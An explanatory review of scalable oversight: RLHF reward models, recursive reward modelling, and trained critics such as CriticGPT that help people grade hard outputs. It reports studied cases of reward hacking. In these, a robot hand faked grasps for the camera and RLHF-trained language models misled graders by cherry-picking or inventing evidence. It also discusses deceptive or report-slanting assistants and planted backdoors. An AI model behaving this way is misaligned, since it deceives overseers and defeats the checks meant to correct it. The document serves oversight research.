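# Supervising AI on tasks too hard to grade directly, by splitting the grading into parts: human effort, cost and generalisation

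## Why some work is too hard for people to grade, and what it means to split the grading

Scalable oversight is supervision meant to stay reliable when an AI model's work exceeds what its supervisors can grade unaided. Developers train many models by asking people which of two outputs is better and pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell which output is better. Decomposed evaluation is one way to handle cases where they cannot. Graders make several smaller judgements about an output, often with help from other models, and a person or a formula combines them into a verdict on the whole.

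### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn higher rewards. The reward is easy to write down for chess, but nobody has a formula for a good summary, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to simulated robots and Atari games. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the version for language models in three steps.

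Developers first train a language model to follow requests. People then compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the developers sample outputs from the first model, now called the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that its outputs score higher.

The reward model gives each output a single number, *r*. It predicts the probability that a person prefers output A to output B from the difference between their two numbers:

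$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula turns the difference of 1 into a probability of about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. If A scored 4 and B still scored 1, the probability would be about 0.95. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. A larger penalty changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues compare this scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

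The reward model is needed because a policy may have to practise for thousands of hours, which is more than people can watch. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of that work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took a person under an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience. For nearly all of that time, the policy was graded by the reward model, which had learned the person's mistakes as well as their good judgement.

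RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert separates it from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which suits domains where developers can check answers automatically. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes some newer reward models that write a critique of an output before scoring it. Even with both developments, work that no program can check still depends on human judgement.

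### Work that people cannot grade directly

The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one or two seconds, which made them very easy to grade. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list reasons why grading can be much harder. An output may be too technical, like x86 machine code (the raw instructions that a processor runs), or too complex, like the layout of a corporate network. It may contain too many numbers, like the internal activations of a neural network. Its effects may also be delayed. For example, someone rating the release of a new gene into an ecosystem cannot see the outcome on the day of grading.

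Even a short answer can be hard to check if it rests on a lot of evidence. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company might have broken. An expert would have to read the records to check these answers, which is a lot of work for a training label. In other cases the answer itself is very long, such as the 50-page mathematical proof that Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use as an example in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They argue that the best models are bringing us closer to a point where people can no longer write hard enough test questions or check whole answers to them.

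Volume is a separate difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that one system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week. Reading a change properly, working out what it should do and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve". At half an hour each, 1,300 changes would take 650 hours to review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that the supply of AI labour grows with computing power, while human oversight does not. This conclusion comes from an economic model, so it gives a direction but not a measured rate. Splitting the grading into smaller judgements may bring a hard output within a person's reach, but it also increases the number of judgements to make.

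### What a policy learns from graders who are wrong

Occasional mistakes by human graders do little harm. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which limits how far any one odd choice can move the scores, and random errors tend to cancel over many comparisons. If the errors all point the same way, though, the reward model learns them as preferences, because nothing in the data marks them as errors. The policy then drifts towards outputs that lead people to make those errors.

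This is a form of reward hacking, which Leike and colleagues define as getting more reward than the designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. The loophole may be only in the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys. A person watching would notice this, and new comparisons gathered during training can correct it.

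The loophole can also be a weakness in the human grader's judgment. OpenAI trained a robot hand to grasp objects, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. More human comparisons from the same camera would have made this worse. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that graders could judge depth.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Paid graders judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. After RLHF, the graders' approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage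 points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The rate at which they accepted wrong outputs (the false positive rate) rose by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programs. The reading models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code, and its partly wrong programs still passed every test the graders tried.

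I expect the direction of the change to be the same in any similar pipeline, but its exact size is specific to this set-up. The models were small, and three minutes is not long for such a passage. Even before RLHF, the graders were wrong on more than 40% of the reading outputs, where guessing would be wrong on half. On the programming task, the training reward only imitated a hurried grader, since a program earned it by passing the two simplest tests available.

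 Wen and colleagues built in no incentive to deceive, and the shift came out of a standard method.

### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

People can keep up with grading stronger models only if grading a task is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks worth solving, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

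Part of the case that checking work can be easier than doing it comes from complexity theory. Given a map of cities and roads, finding a round trip that visits every city exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly by following it. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and those that are quick to solve form the class P. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. Guan and colleagues point to recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP could still be true if the stronger conjecture is false, but these results are a reason not to treat the formal analogy as settled.

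Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives the example of peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how reliable the reviews are, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on about 63% of all papers, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Still, the reviews give some information about a paper's quality for roughly a hundredth of the effort of writing it.

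John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that such examples are hand-picked, since NP is by definition the class where checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. One reply in the essay's comments is that a grader can send back any program whose behaviour is unclear. That seems right for honest work, but it is less reassuring if the policy's outputs have adapted to what the grader misses, because a flawed program may then look clear. The 2022 essay similarly concedes that when a reviewer dare not run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

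Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception. An answer takes one word, and a coin toss gets it right half the time. But a grader who wants to know whether "yes" is correct has to work out the answer, so grading is the same job as answering. The company records example has this form.

Asking for an explanation can restore the advantage, because checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one. If the model says that the company broke a disclosure law and cites two memos, a lawyer can read them and the statute. An answer of "no" is harder to support, because the evidence for it is the absence of a violation anywhere in the record. Marro and colleagues work with the same asymmetry in mathematics, where people rule on one alleged error at a time. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer with no confirmed errors may still contain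 one that the critics missed.

An explanation can also mislead. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and RLHF made its arguments for wrong answers more convincing. An explanation helps graders only when they can check it against something in the time they have.

### Splitting the task and splitting its evaluation

A developer can split either the task or its evaluation. Leike and colleagues use the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. To split the task, the developer would have one model draft an outline, others write the chapters and another join them up. To split the evaluation, the developer would have one model write the whole novel and use other models, called assistants, to help a person grade it. The assistants would summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess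 the flow of the prose, and the person would use their reports to grade the book.

Splitting the task restricts the writing, because separate models have to produce the novel in pieces, and a twist in the last chapter that depends on a detail in the second may get lost. Splitting the evaluation avoids this problem, but the parts have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the ending follows from the plot, training gives the policy no incentive to make it follow, and Leike and colleagues warn that a neglected aspect may change in any direction. Recursive reward modelling, their proposal for training each new model with the help of earlier ones, splits the evaluation.

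### Three measures of human involvement

"Human feedback" can mean glancing at a video or spending a week on a legal file. These tasks differ in the number of judgements, the time each takes and the expertise each needs. A judgement is one recorded decision by a person, such as a comparison or a rating. The table compares work already described on these three measures. Only its first row covers judgements that people made to train a policy.

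| What people judged | Number | Time for each | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of robots and Atari games (Christiano and colleagues) | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | 3–5 seconds | Mostly contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task |
| Answers about a long passage (Wen and colleagues) | Outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions | Up to 3 minutes | Experienced readers, native speakers of English |
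| Programs (Wen and colleagues) | Outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 problems | Up to 10 minutes | Computing and engineering students who knew Python |
| Conference papers (*Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*) | 4 reviews per paper | About 3 hours | Peer reviewers |

The number of judgements is a poor measure of human effort on its own, because the time each one takes can vary so much. 5,500 judgements take under eight hours at five seconds each, but more than 900 hours at ten minutes each. More judgements or more time cannot always make up for a lack of expertise. For example, a thousand people who cannot read machine code will not grade it correctly by voting. Splitting the grading usually means collecting more judgements, in the hope that each one needs less time and expertise.

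## Recursive reward modelling, step by step

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeats ordinary reward modelling in rounds. The model produced in each round helps people grade in the next one.

### The procedure

The 2018 proposal calls the models agents and numbers them by round.

1. Developers choose a task that people can grade on their own, and train agent $A_1$ on it with ordinary RLHF.
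2. Developers choose a harder task, one where $A_1$'s work is useful to a grader. They train agent $A_2$ on it in the same way, except that people now have $A_1$'s help with each output they grade.
3. In round $k$, people grade agent $A_k$ with help from agent $A_{k-1}$.

The assistant may look up background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret the internal activations of the agent being evaluated, or solve a sub-problem the person has split off. $A_1$ learns to help someone judge $A_2$'s work, and may never attempt that work itself.

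Each round takes in a set of tasks, the previous agent and some of people's time. It produces a set of recorded judgements, a reward model fitted to them, and a new agent. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, express reward modelling in two equations, which look like this in slightly simplified notation:

$$r_i = M(s_i \mid d_1, \dots, d_{i-1}), \qquad d_i = G(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_i, a_i; \theta)$$

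The reward model $M$, trained on all earlier feedback $d$, computes the reward $r_i$ at step $i$ from the current state $s_i$. A process $G$ produces the feedback from the agent's states and actions so far and the person's preferences $\theta$. In ordinary reward modelling, $G$ is a person who watches and chooses. In the recursive version, $G$ also includes earlier agents as the person's assistants, and the rest of the structure stays the same. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish a person's own mistake from one that an assistant caused. If an assistant's summary of a novel omits a plot hole, the grade may be the same as if the person had read the whole book and missed it.

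### The person's part, and why the assistant's task must be narrower

The user gives feedback in every round. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company where managers evaluate only their own staff, with help from other teams. In this comparison, the user teaches the employees their jobs, teaches the managers how to evaluate them, and gives the chief executive instructions. As the rounds go on, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to assistants they have come to trust. The user never has to perform the task, only to judge the result, though they may also comment on how an agent reached it.

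The chain has to end in a task a person can grade alone, so Leike and colleagues require each assistant to have a simpler task in a narrower domain than the agent it helps to grade. If helping to grade a novel were as hard as writing one, people would need a second assistant to help grade the first, a third to help grade the second, and so on without end.

This requirement is about tasks, so the assistant does not have to be a weaker model. It can be a very capable model doing a narrow job. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) prefers to describe the problem as supervising agents on hard tasks, rather than supervising agents smarter than people. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that if evaluating work is easier than producing it, a person with an assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable model that has to produce the work.

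The same essay gives examples of tasks that are harder to evaluate than to do. You can sign your name in a second, but a stranger will struggle to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but recognising that the encrypted file shows a dog is very hard. A task like this can break the chain at any step. The essay concedes that the method will not scale indefinitely, but argues that it only has to scale far enough to supervise research on making AI systems safe.

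### Training all the levels together

Training one agent after another is the easiest version to understand, but Leike and colleagues suggest that training them all at once might make more sense in practice. An assistant that finishes training early has practised only on the outputs available at the time. As the next agent improves, its outputs change, and the assistant may miss new kinds of flaws.

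Frozen reward models fail in a similar way. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's real game score fell sharply. The experiment did not involve an assistant, but a frozen assistant would probably cause the same problem. With joint training, people keep grading both the assistant's help and the agent's outputs as they change, which gives them a chance to notice the problem.

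The agents may also share parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or even be copies of one model. The same model would then write the novel and, under different instructions, report on it to the grader. This keeps the assistant roughly as capable as the author, but the two may have the same blind spots. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, raised this worry about AI systems that do research. The reader argued that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, while closely related models may all make the same one. The concern is at least as strong for a model that reviews its own copy.

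Sharing parameters also doesn't remove the need to train the model for the assistant's role. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trained a single model to split up tasks, solve the parts and evaluate the results, and found that each ability needed its own training signal.

### The novel, worked through

In the fantasy novel example, developers also use reward modelling to train the assistant on its four checks. Leike and colleagues do not say how people would grade each one, so the last column of the table gives one plausible way.

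| Check | What the person receives | How people could grade the assistant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | A list of errors and where they are | Look up the listed errors, then proofread a few pages for missed ones |
| Flow of the prose | An assessment with sample passages | Read the passages and choose the better of two assessments |
| Plot | A summary of a few pages | Compare two summaries with the book, or with summaries of its chapters |
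| Character development | An account of each main character, with chapter references | Follow the references and look for important scenes left out |

Leike and colleagues consider each of these jobs strictly simpler than writing a novel, because it covers one aspect of the book and needs much less text. They add, correctly, that most educated people could do them. But someone who grades a plot summary has to know the plot, which means reading the book. The plot check therefore needs another level beneath it. People could first train an agent to summarise single chapters, which they can read in full, and then use the chapter summaries to grade summaries of the whole book. OpenAI later tried this kind of chain in its book summarisation experiment.

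The assistant could save people a lot of time. A novel of 100,000 words takes 400 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so comparing two novels takes more than 13 hours. If the assistant's reports total 2,000 words per novel, reading both sets takes 16 minutes. People also spend time training the assistant, so it saves time overall only if it helps with many comparisons.

The checks also work at different scales. Leike and colleagues suggest that the reward model could have matching levels, with low-level feedback on spelling, fluency and tone, and high-level feedback on plot and character, which nobody can judge from a single paragraph. If the agent also plans at these levels, the feedback at each one can train the corresponding part of the agent. A low score for a weak ending would then train the part that plans the book, without the need to identify which of 100,000 words caused the problem.

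### What happens when the split leaves something out

The four checks don't measure whether the book is original. Suppose the person marks each aspect out of ten and adds the results. An original draft gets 7 for plot, 7 for characters, 7 for prose and 9 for spelling, for a total of 30. Another draft copies long stretches of an admired novel and gets 9 for everything, for a total of 36. A person who sees only the reports prefers the copy. After enough comparisons like this, the reward model gives copied drafts higher scores, and the policy learns to copy.

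Leike and colleagues therefore require the split to be exhaustive. In this example, copying raises the marks for plot, characters and prose, so training steadily pushes towards copying and away from originality. Omitting an aspect does the most damage when neglecting it makes the others easier to improve. If the aspect is unrelated to the others, training leaves it to chance.

As a remedy, Leike and colleagues propose applying the method to the split itself. One agent proposes a list of checks for grading novels, and a second agent, the critic, names aspects the list omits. The critic might point out that no check compares the text with published books. The person then has to decide whether originality matters for a novel, which is much easier than thinking of everything that matters. The 2018 proposal doesn't specify how to reward the two agents, but developers could reward the critic for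 each omission the person confirms, and the proposer for lists in which the critic finds no omissions.

The critic is most useful where people don't know what to look for. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives the example of a backdoor, hidden behaviour that someone can plant in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who has never heard of this will miss it in the training code. If the critic suggests checking where the random numbers come from, the reviewer can at least investigate. If neither identifies this risk, the list will look complete even though it isn't.

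As an alternative, Leike and colleagues suggest judging a proposed split by its real-world results. For novels, this could mean checking whether readers liked the books that scored well. Such evidence can expose an omission nobody thought of, but it arrives late, and delayed effects are one reason people need help with grading.

### The analogy with alternating quantifiers

Leike and colleagues also argue that adding levels lets people supervise a wider class of problems. They use an analogy from logic that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had introduced in their work on debate between AI systems. Logicians write ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for every". Ordinary reward modelling resembles the formula $\exists x\, \varphi(x)$. The agent looks for an output $x$, and the person checks whether it passes a test $\varphi$. With an assistant, the formula becomes

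$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

Jan Leike explains $x$ and $y$ in a comment under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a forum post that announced the proposal. One agent proposes a plan $x$, and another proposes the largest weakness $y$ in the plan. The person judges the plan by whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is. If the plan passes, $\varphi(x,y)$ is true and the planner wins; otherwise the critic wins. To be sure of winning, the planner needs a plan that passes whatever weakness the critic raises.

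The person looks at only one weakness, yet the formula says "for every". This works if the critic has found the worst weakness, because a plan that survives the worst one survives the rest. If the person gives a score $s(x,y)$ instead of a pass or fail, the ideal outcome of training is the plan that achieves

$$\max_x \min_y \; s(x, y)$$

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two plans for moving its records to new software. A person scores each plan after a critic points out a weakness in it. The person gives plan A 8 if the critic points out a problem with staff training and 3 if it points out an untested backup. Plan B gets 6 and 5 for the same problems. If the critic always finds the worst weakness, plan B wins by 5 to 3. If the critic misses the untested backup in plan A, plan A wins with 8. The person may judge every weakness the critic points out correctly and still choose the plan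 that could lose the records.

Another level, in which an agent answers the criticism, would add "there exists a reply $z$" to the formula. A mate-in-two chess problem has this form: White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a move that gives checkmate. Mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations between "there exists" and "for every", and Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. That inference seems weak, because trained agents may not be able to answer a question just because it can be written in this form.

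The levels are easy to confuse with the steps of a calculation. A commenter under Vika's post asked how the analogy applies to adding 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, where one agent delegates 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 to others. Leike replied that this example splits the task, whereas recursive reward modelling splits only the evaluation.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post, proves a formal version of the analogy. It assumes that the person reliably solves any problem in P, the class of problems that are quick to solve, and that the models reach the best possible performance in training. Under these assumptions, one version of recursive reward modelling can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends the result to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential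 time.

In the follow-up's proof, the person simulates a computer. To grade an answer about the computer's state after step 100, the person asks the model about the relevant parts of its state after step 99 and works out one more step. Since the starting state is known and each step follows from the one before, an optimal model is correct about every step. The person could never check the whole calculation and trusts the answer only because the model is optimal. But a real person who makes a mistake once in a thousand steps on average would complete a thousand steps without error only about 37% of the time, and the proof allows for exponentially many steps.

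Real training doesn't reach the optimum either. Paul Christiano, who developed the related framework of iterated amplification, calls the analogy "loose" for this reason in a comment under Vika's post. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* goes further, arguing that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, nobody can build the optimal models, so a safety argument that relies on them does not cover the models people can build. Another commenter replies that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful. I think both are right. A method that fails even with perfect training is unlikely to work in practice, so the theorem removes one reason for rejecting this one, but it gives no estimate of how often a real critic will miss the worst weakness.

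Wei Dai, also commenting under Vika's post, raised the concern that people's judgement may be sound only in familiar conditions, and that a capable AI system could change their surroundings quickly. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the scope of the proposal, which concerns aligning a single agent with a single user. Wei Dai replied that it is hard even to define that goal without saying what should happen when the user's judgement is unreliable.

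### Strategies that no person would have thought of

Recursive reward modelling is a form of iterated amplification, which alternates between using help to make a model more capable and training a new model to match the result. In the imitative version, the new model copies answers that a person produced with a model's help, whereas in recursive reward modelling the person only has to grade the new model's outputs.

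Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, argues that imitation with perfect training would lead to the equivalent of an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Recursive reward modelling can go beyond that, because its agents can consider ideas that no human would ever produce. Unlike training an agent to maximise a person's short-term approval, it can also reward the result of a long series of actions, so the agent can learn long-term strategies. Hubinger considers both properties possible gains in performance and possible dangers.

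Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, shows the attraction of this approach. Leike and colleagues describe it as a move that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The rules of Go settle who won, but people grading a business strategy with an assistant's help may give the same grade to a brilliant strategy and one that only looks brilliant. Any harm from a long-term strategy may also appear after the grading is over.

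Hubinger also warns that the agents could compete. If they value the final output differently, they might try to control the process, which would hurt both performance and safety. For instance, an assistant that favoured one kind of novel could slant its plot summaries to get that kind rewarded.

Hubinger considers it a very open question whether the system would be safe even with perfect training, partly because reward modelling itself might produce deceptive agents. If it does so more often than imitation does, oversight will be harder. But reward modelling might also produce assistants that are better at inspecting other models, which would make oversight easier. Hubinger's analysis is conceptual and does not establish which effect is larger.

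### What developers have built since 2018

Ordinary RLHF is the first round, and developers have also built assistants for the second. Leike, Wu and Yeh presented OpenAI's trained critics as a step towards the full method, but acknowledged that people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate the summaries in their experiment. The task was therefore too easy to test the method on the work people most need help evaluating.

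*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds more levels of models. Its grader writes critiques and is rewarded both for reaching the right verdict and for matching critiques written by people. The match is measured by F1, which is high only if the grader makes most of the points in the human critique and few others. Two small models trained this way did consistently better than versions rewarded only for the verdict. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also propose a further model, MetaRM, to reduce the need for them. People's judgements therefore pass through one or two models before they reach a policy. In recursive reward modelling, by contrast, a person would read the critiques and make the final judgement.

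*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* comes closer to using one model in several roles. Its model writes rubrics, or lists of criteria, for grading the parts of a task, and learns to write better ones by comparing its rankings with verified outcomes. This works when outcomes can be verified, but recursive reward modelling is meant for tasks whose outcomes are hard to verify.

None of these systems combines the main parts of the 2018 proposal: several levels of assistants, trained together, with people grading at every level and a final task that those people could not have graded alone. The systems also don't have one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another look for omissions.

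*Alignment is not solved*, written from inside Anthropic, reports little progress on the hard "fuzzy" tasks these techniques are intended for, even though the company's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. It suggests, as a best guess, that the fuzzy tasks with available labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the techniques have little to add. A better test would need tasks where reasoning helps and reliable labels exist, but such labels are hard to get for work that people cannot grade.

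## Having models point out flaws for people to check

The simplest assistant for a human grader is a critic, a model that reads an output and points out specific flaws. The grader checks each alleged flaw and then grades the output.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. A user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The model's program checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. The critic model points out that a folder whose name starts the same way would also pass. A reviewer might never think of this, but can confirm it in seconds by imagining a folder called "/safedir_old".

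This method works only if the critic model finds the flaws that matter and the person can tell real flaws from invented ones. Early research focused on the critic, but newer experiments suggest that the person may be the less reliable of the two.

### Training a critic on human examples

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries by imitating human critiques. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. People first wrote summaries, and a model trained on them produced new ones. People then marked whether each new summary had a flaw and wrote critiques of the flawed ones. In the last round, people judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. A single model learned all of these tasks, so that the critic could point out any mistake the summariser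 could recognise.

The researchers then asked labellers to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could. Some labellers worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. With this help, labellers reported about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, up from 54% without help, and the average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

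Longer lists of flaws are an improvement only if the flaws are real. To test this, some people wrote summaries, hid a flaw in each and recorded what it was. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with a model's help and 27% without. The people who had hidden the flaws also judged the labellers' other critiques, and considered 71% of critiques valid with help and 73% without. The proportion of false critiques hardly changed, but because labellers made more critiques in total with help, the number of false ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and the number of valid ones from roughly 0.62 to 0.96.

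Saunders and colleagues also found that models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to name the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, but this gap did not clearly narrow. The gap matters because a person can do little with a model's judgment that a summary is flawed unless the model also names a flaw to check.

### Planting errors whose location is known

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic for code, CriticGPT, with RLHF instead of imitation. This requires people to say which of several critiques of a program is best, which is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the program. They may struggle to verify an obscure claim, and they won't penalise a critique for omitting a bug they missed themselves. Many programs also have no serious bug to find. The researchers' solution was to have people insert bugs:

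1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT, and describes it as if they had caught it in code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, one of which is their own description of the bug. They rate whether each critique caught the bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial points or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
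4. The researchers use the overall rankings to train the critic with RLHF in the usual way.

Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that graded ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

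Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted ones. The researchers therefore also tested it on programs with natural bugs, though only bugs that graders had already found. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these programs to human ones 63% of the time.

In a third test, the researchers looked for flaws that people had missed by running the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first grader had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second grader reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second graders substantially lowered the rating of only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison shows that the critic is useful for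 choosing which answers to recheck. It is weaker evidence that critiques improve a grader's judgement, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

The critics did not significantly help contractors with hard competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct program and an incorrect one without running any code. The researchers had to sample many programs to find a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at each, and they suspect this imbalance is why the critics didn't help. The result is worrying because a policy trained against a critic also gets many attempts to find flaws that the critic misses.

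McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on grades given with the critic's help, which would have been the most direct test. They assumed that finding more bugs leads to better training data, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own.

### Missed flaws and invented flaws

A critic that makes more claims catches more real flaws and also invents more. Recall is the share of real flaws that a critic reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. CriticGPT has a setting that trades one for the other. It generates 28 candidate critiques of a program and keeps the one with the highest value of

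$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique highlights, and developers choose $\lambda$. Suppose a short critique scores 1.8 and highlights two passages, while a long one scores 1.2 and highlights five. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the short one wins by 2.0 to 1.7, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins by 2.7 to 2.4.

Adding a person improved the trade-off between writing comprehensive critiques and inventing problems. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering.

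The best balance depends on what a false alarm costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer and give a formula for the value of showing a comment to a programmer:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

If catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, the comment is worth showing when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If catching a trivial flaw saves only 6 minutes, the chance has to exceed 94%. OpenAI chose to favour precision, reasoning that programmers would ignore a reviewer that raised too many false alarms. For the automated checks used in training, it instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible. Training with human graders falls in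 between, because false alarms use up the graders' time, but the policy learns that the flaws they miss are acceptable.

Missed flaws are also harder to measure than false alarms. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing models that judge the work of AI agents, used human reviewers to check only the steps that a judge model had flagged. This saved them from reading every step, but it tested the judges' precision more thoroughly than their recall. A grading pipeline that saves effort this way has the same limitation.

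### What newer critics can do

CriticGPT read short, self-contained programs. OpenAI's later reviewer can search a whole codebase and run code. Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes from outside the company each day. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate measures usefulness more than correctness, since an author may follow bad advice or ignore good advice.

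A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weaker model, which no person checked, raised a stronger model's score from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. This is probably because noticing that an answer ignored an instruction takes less knowledge than noticing an error in physics.

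Planted errors are now also used to test critics. For *Tampered ML* (2026), researchers made pairs of machine learning research proposals that differed by one inserted flaw, and asked models which proposal was better. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on the order of the two proposals. They also favoured proposals that were specific and followed conventional practice, even when those features contained the flaw. The researchers consider their accuracy figures optimistic because real proposals have several weaknesses at once and come without a clean copy for comparison.

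### Critiques of critiques

If an output is too hard to judge even with a critique, a person could judge a critique of the critique instead. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as checking an answer can be easier than finding it, and that the same holds at each further level of critique.

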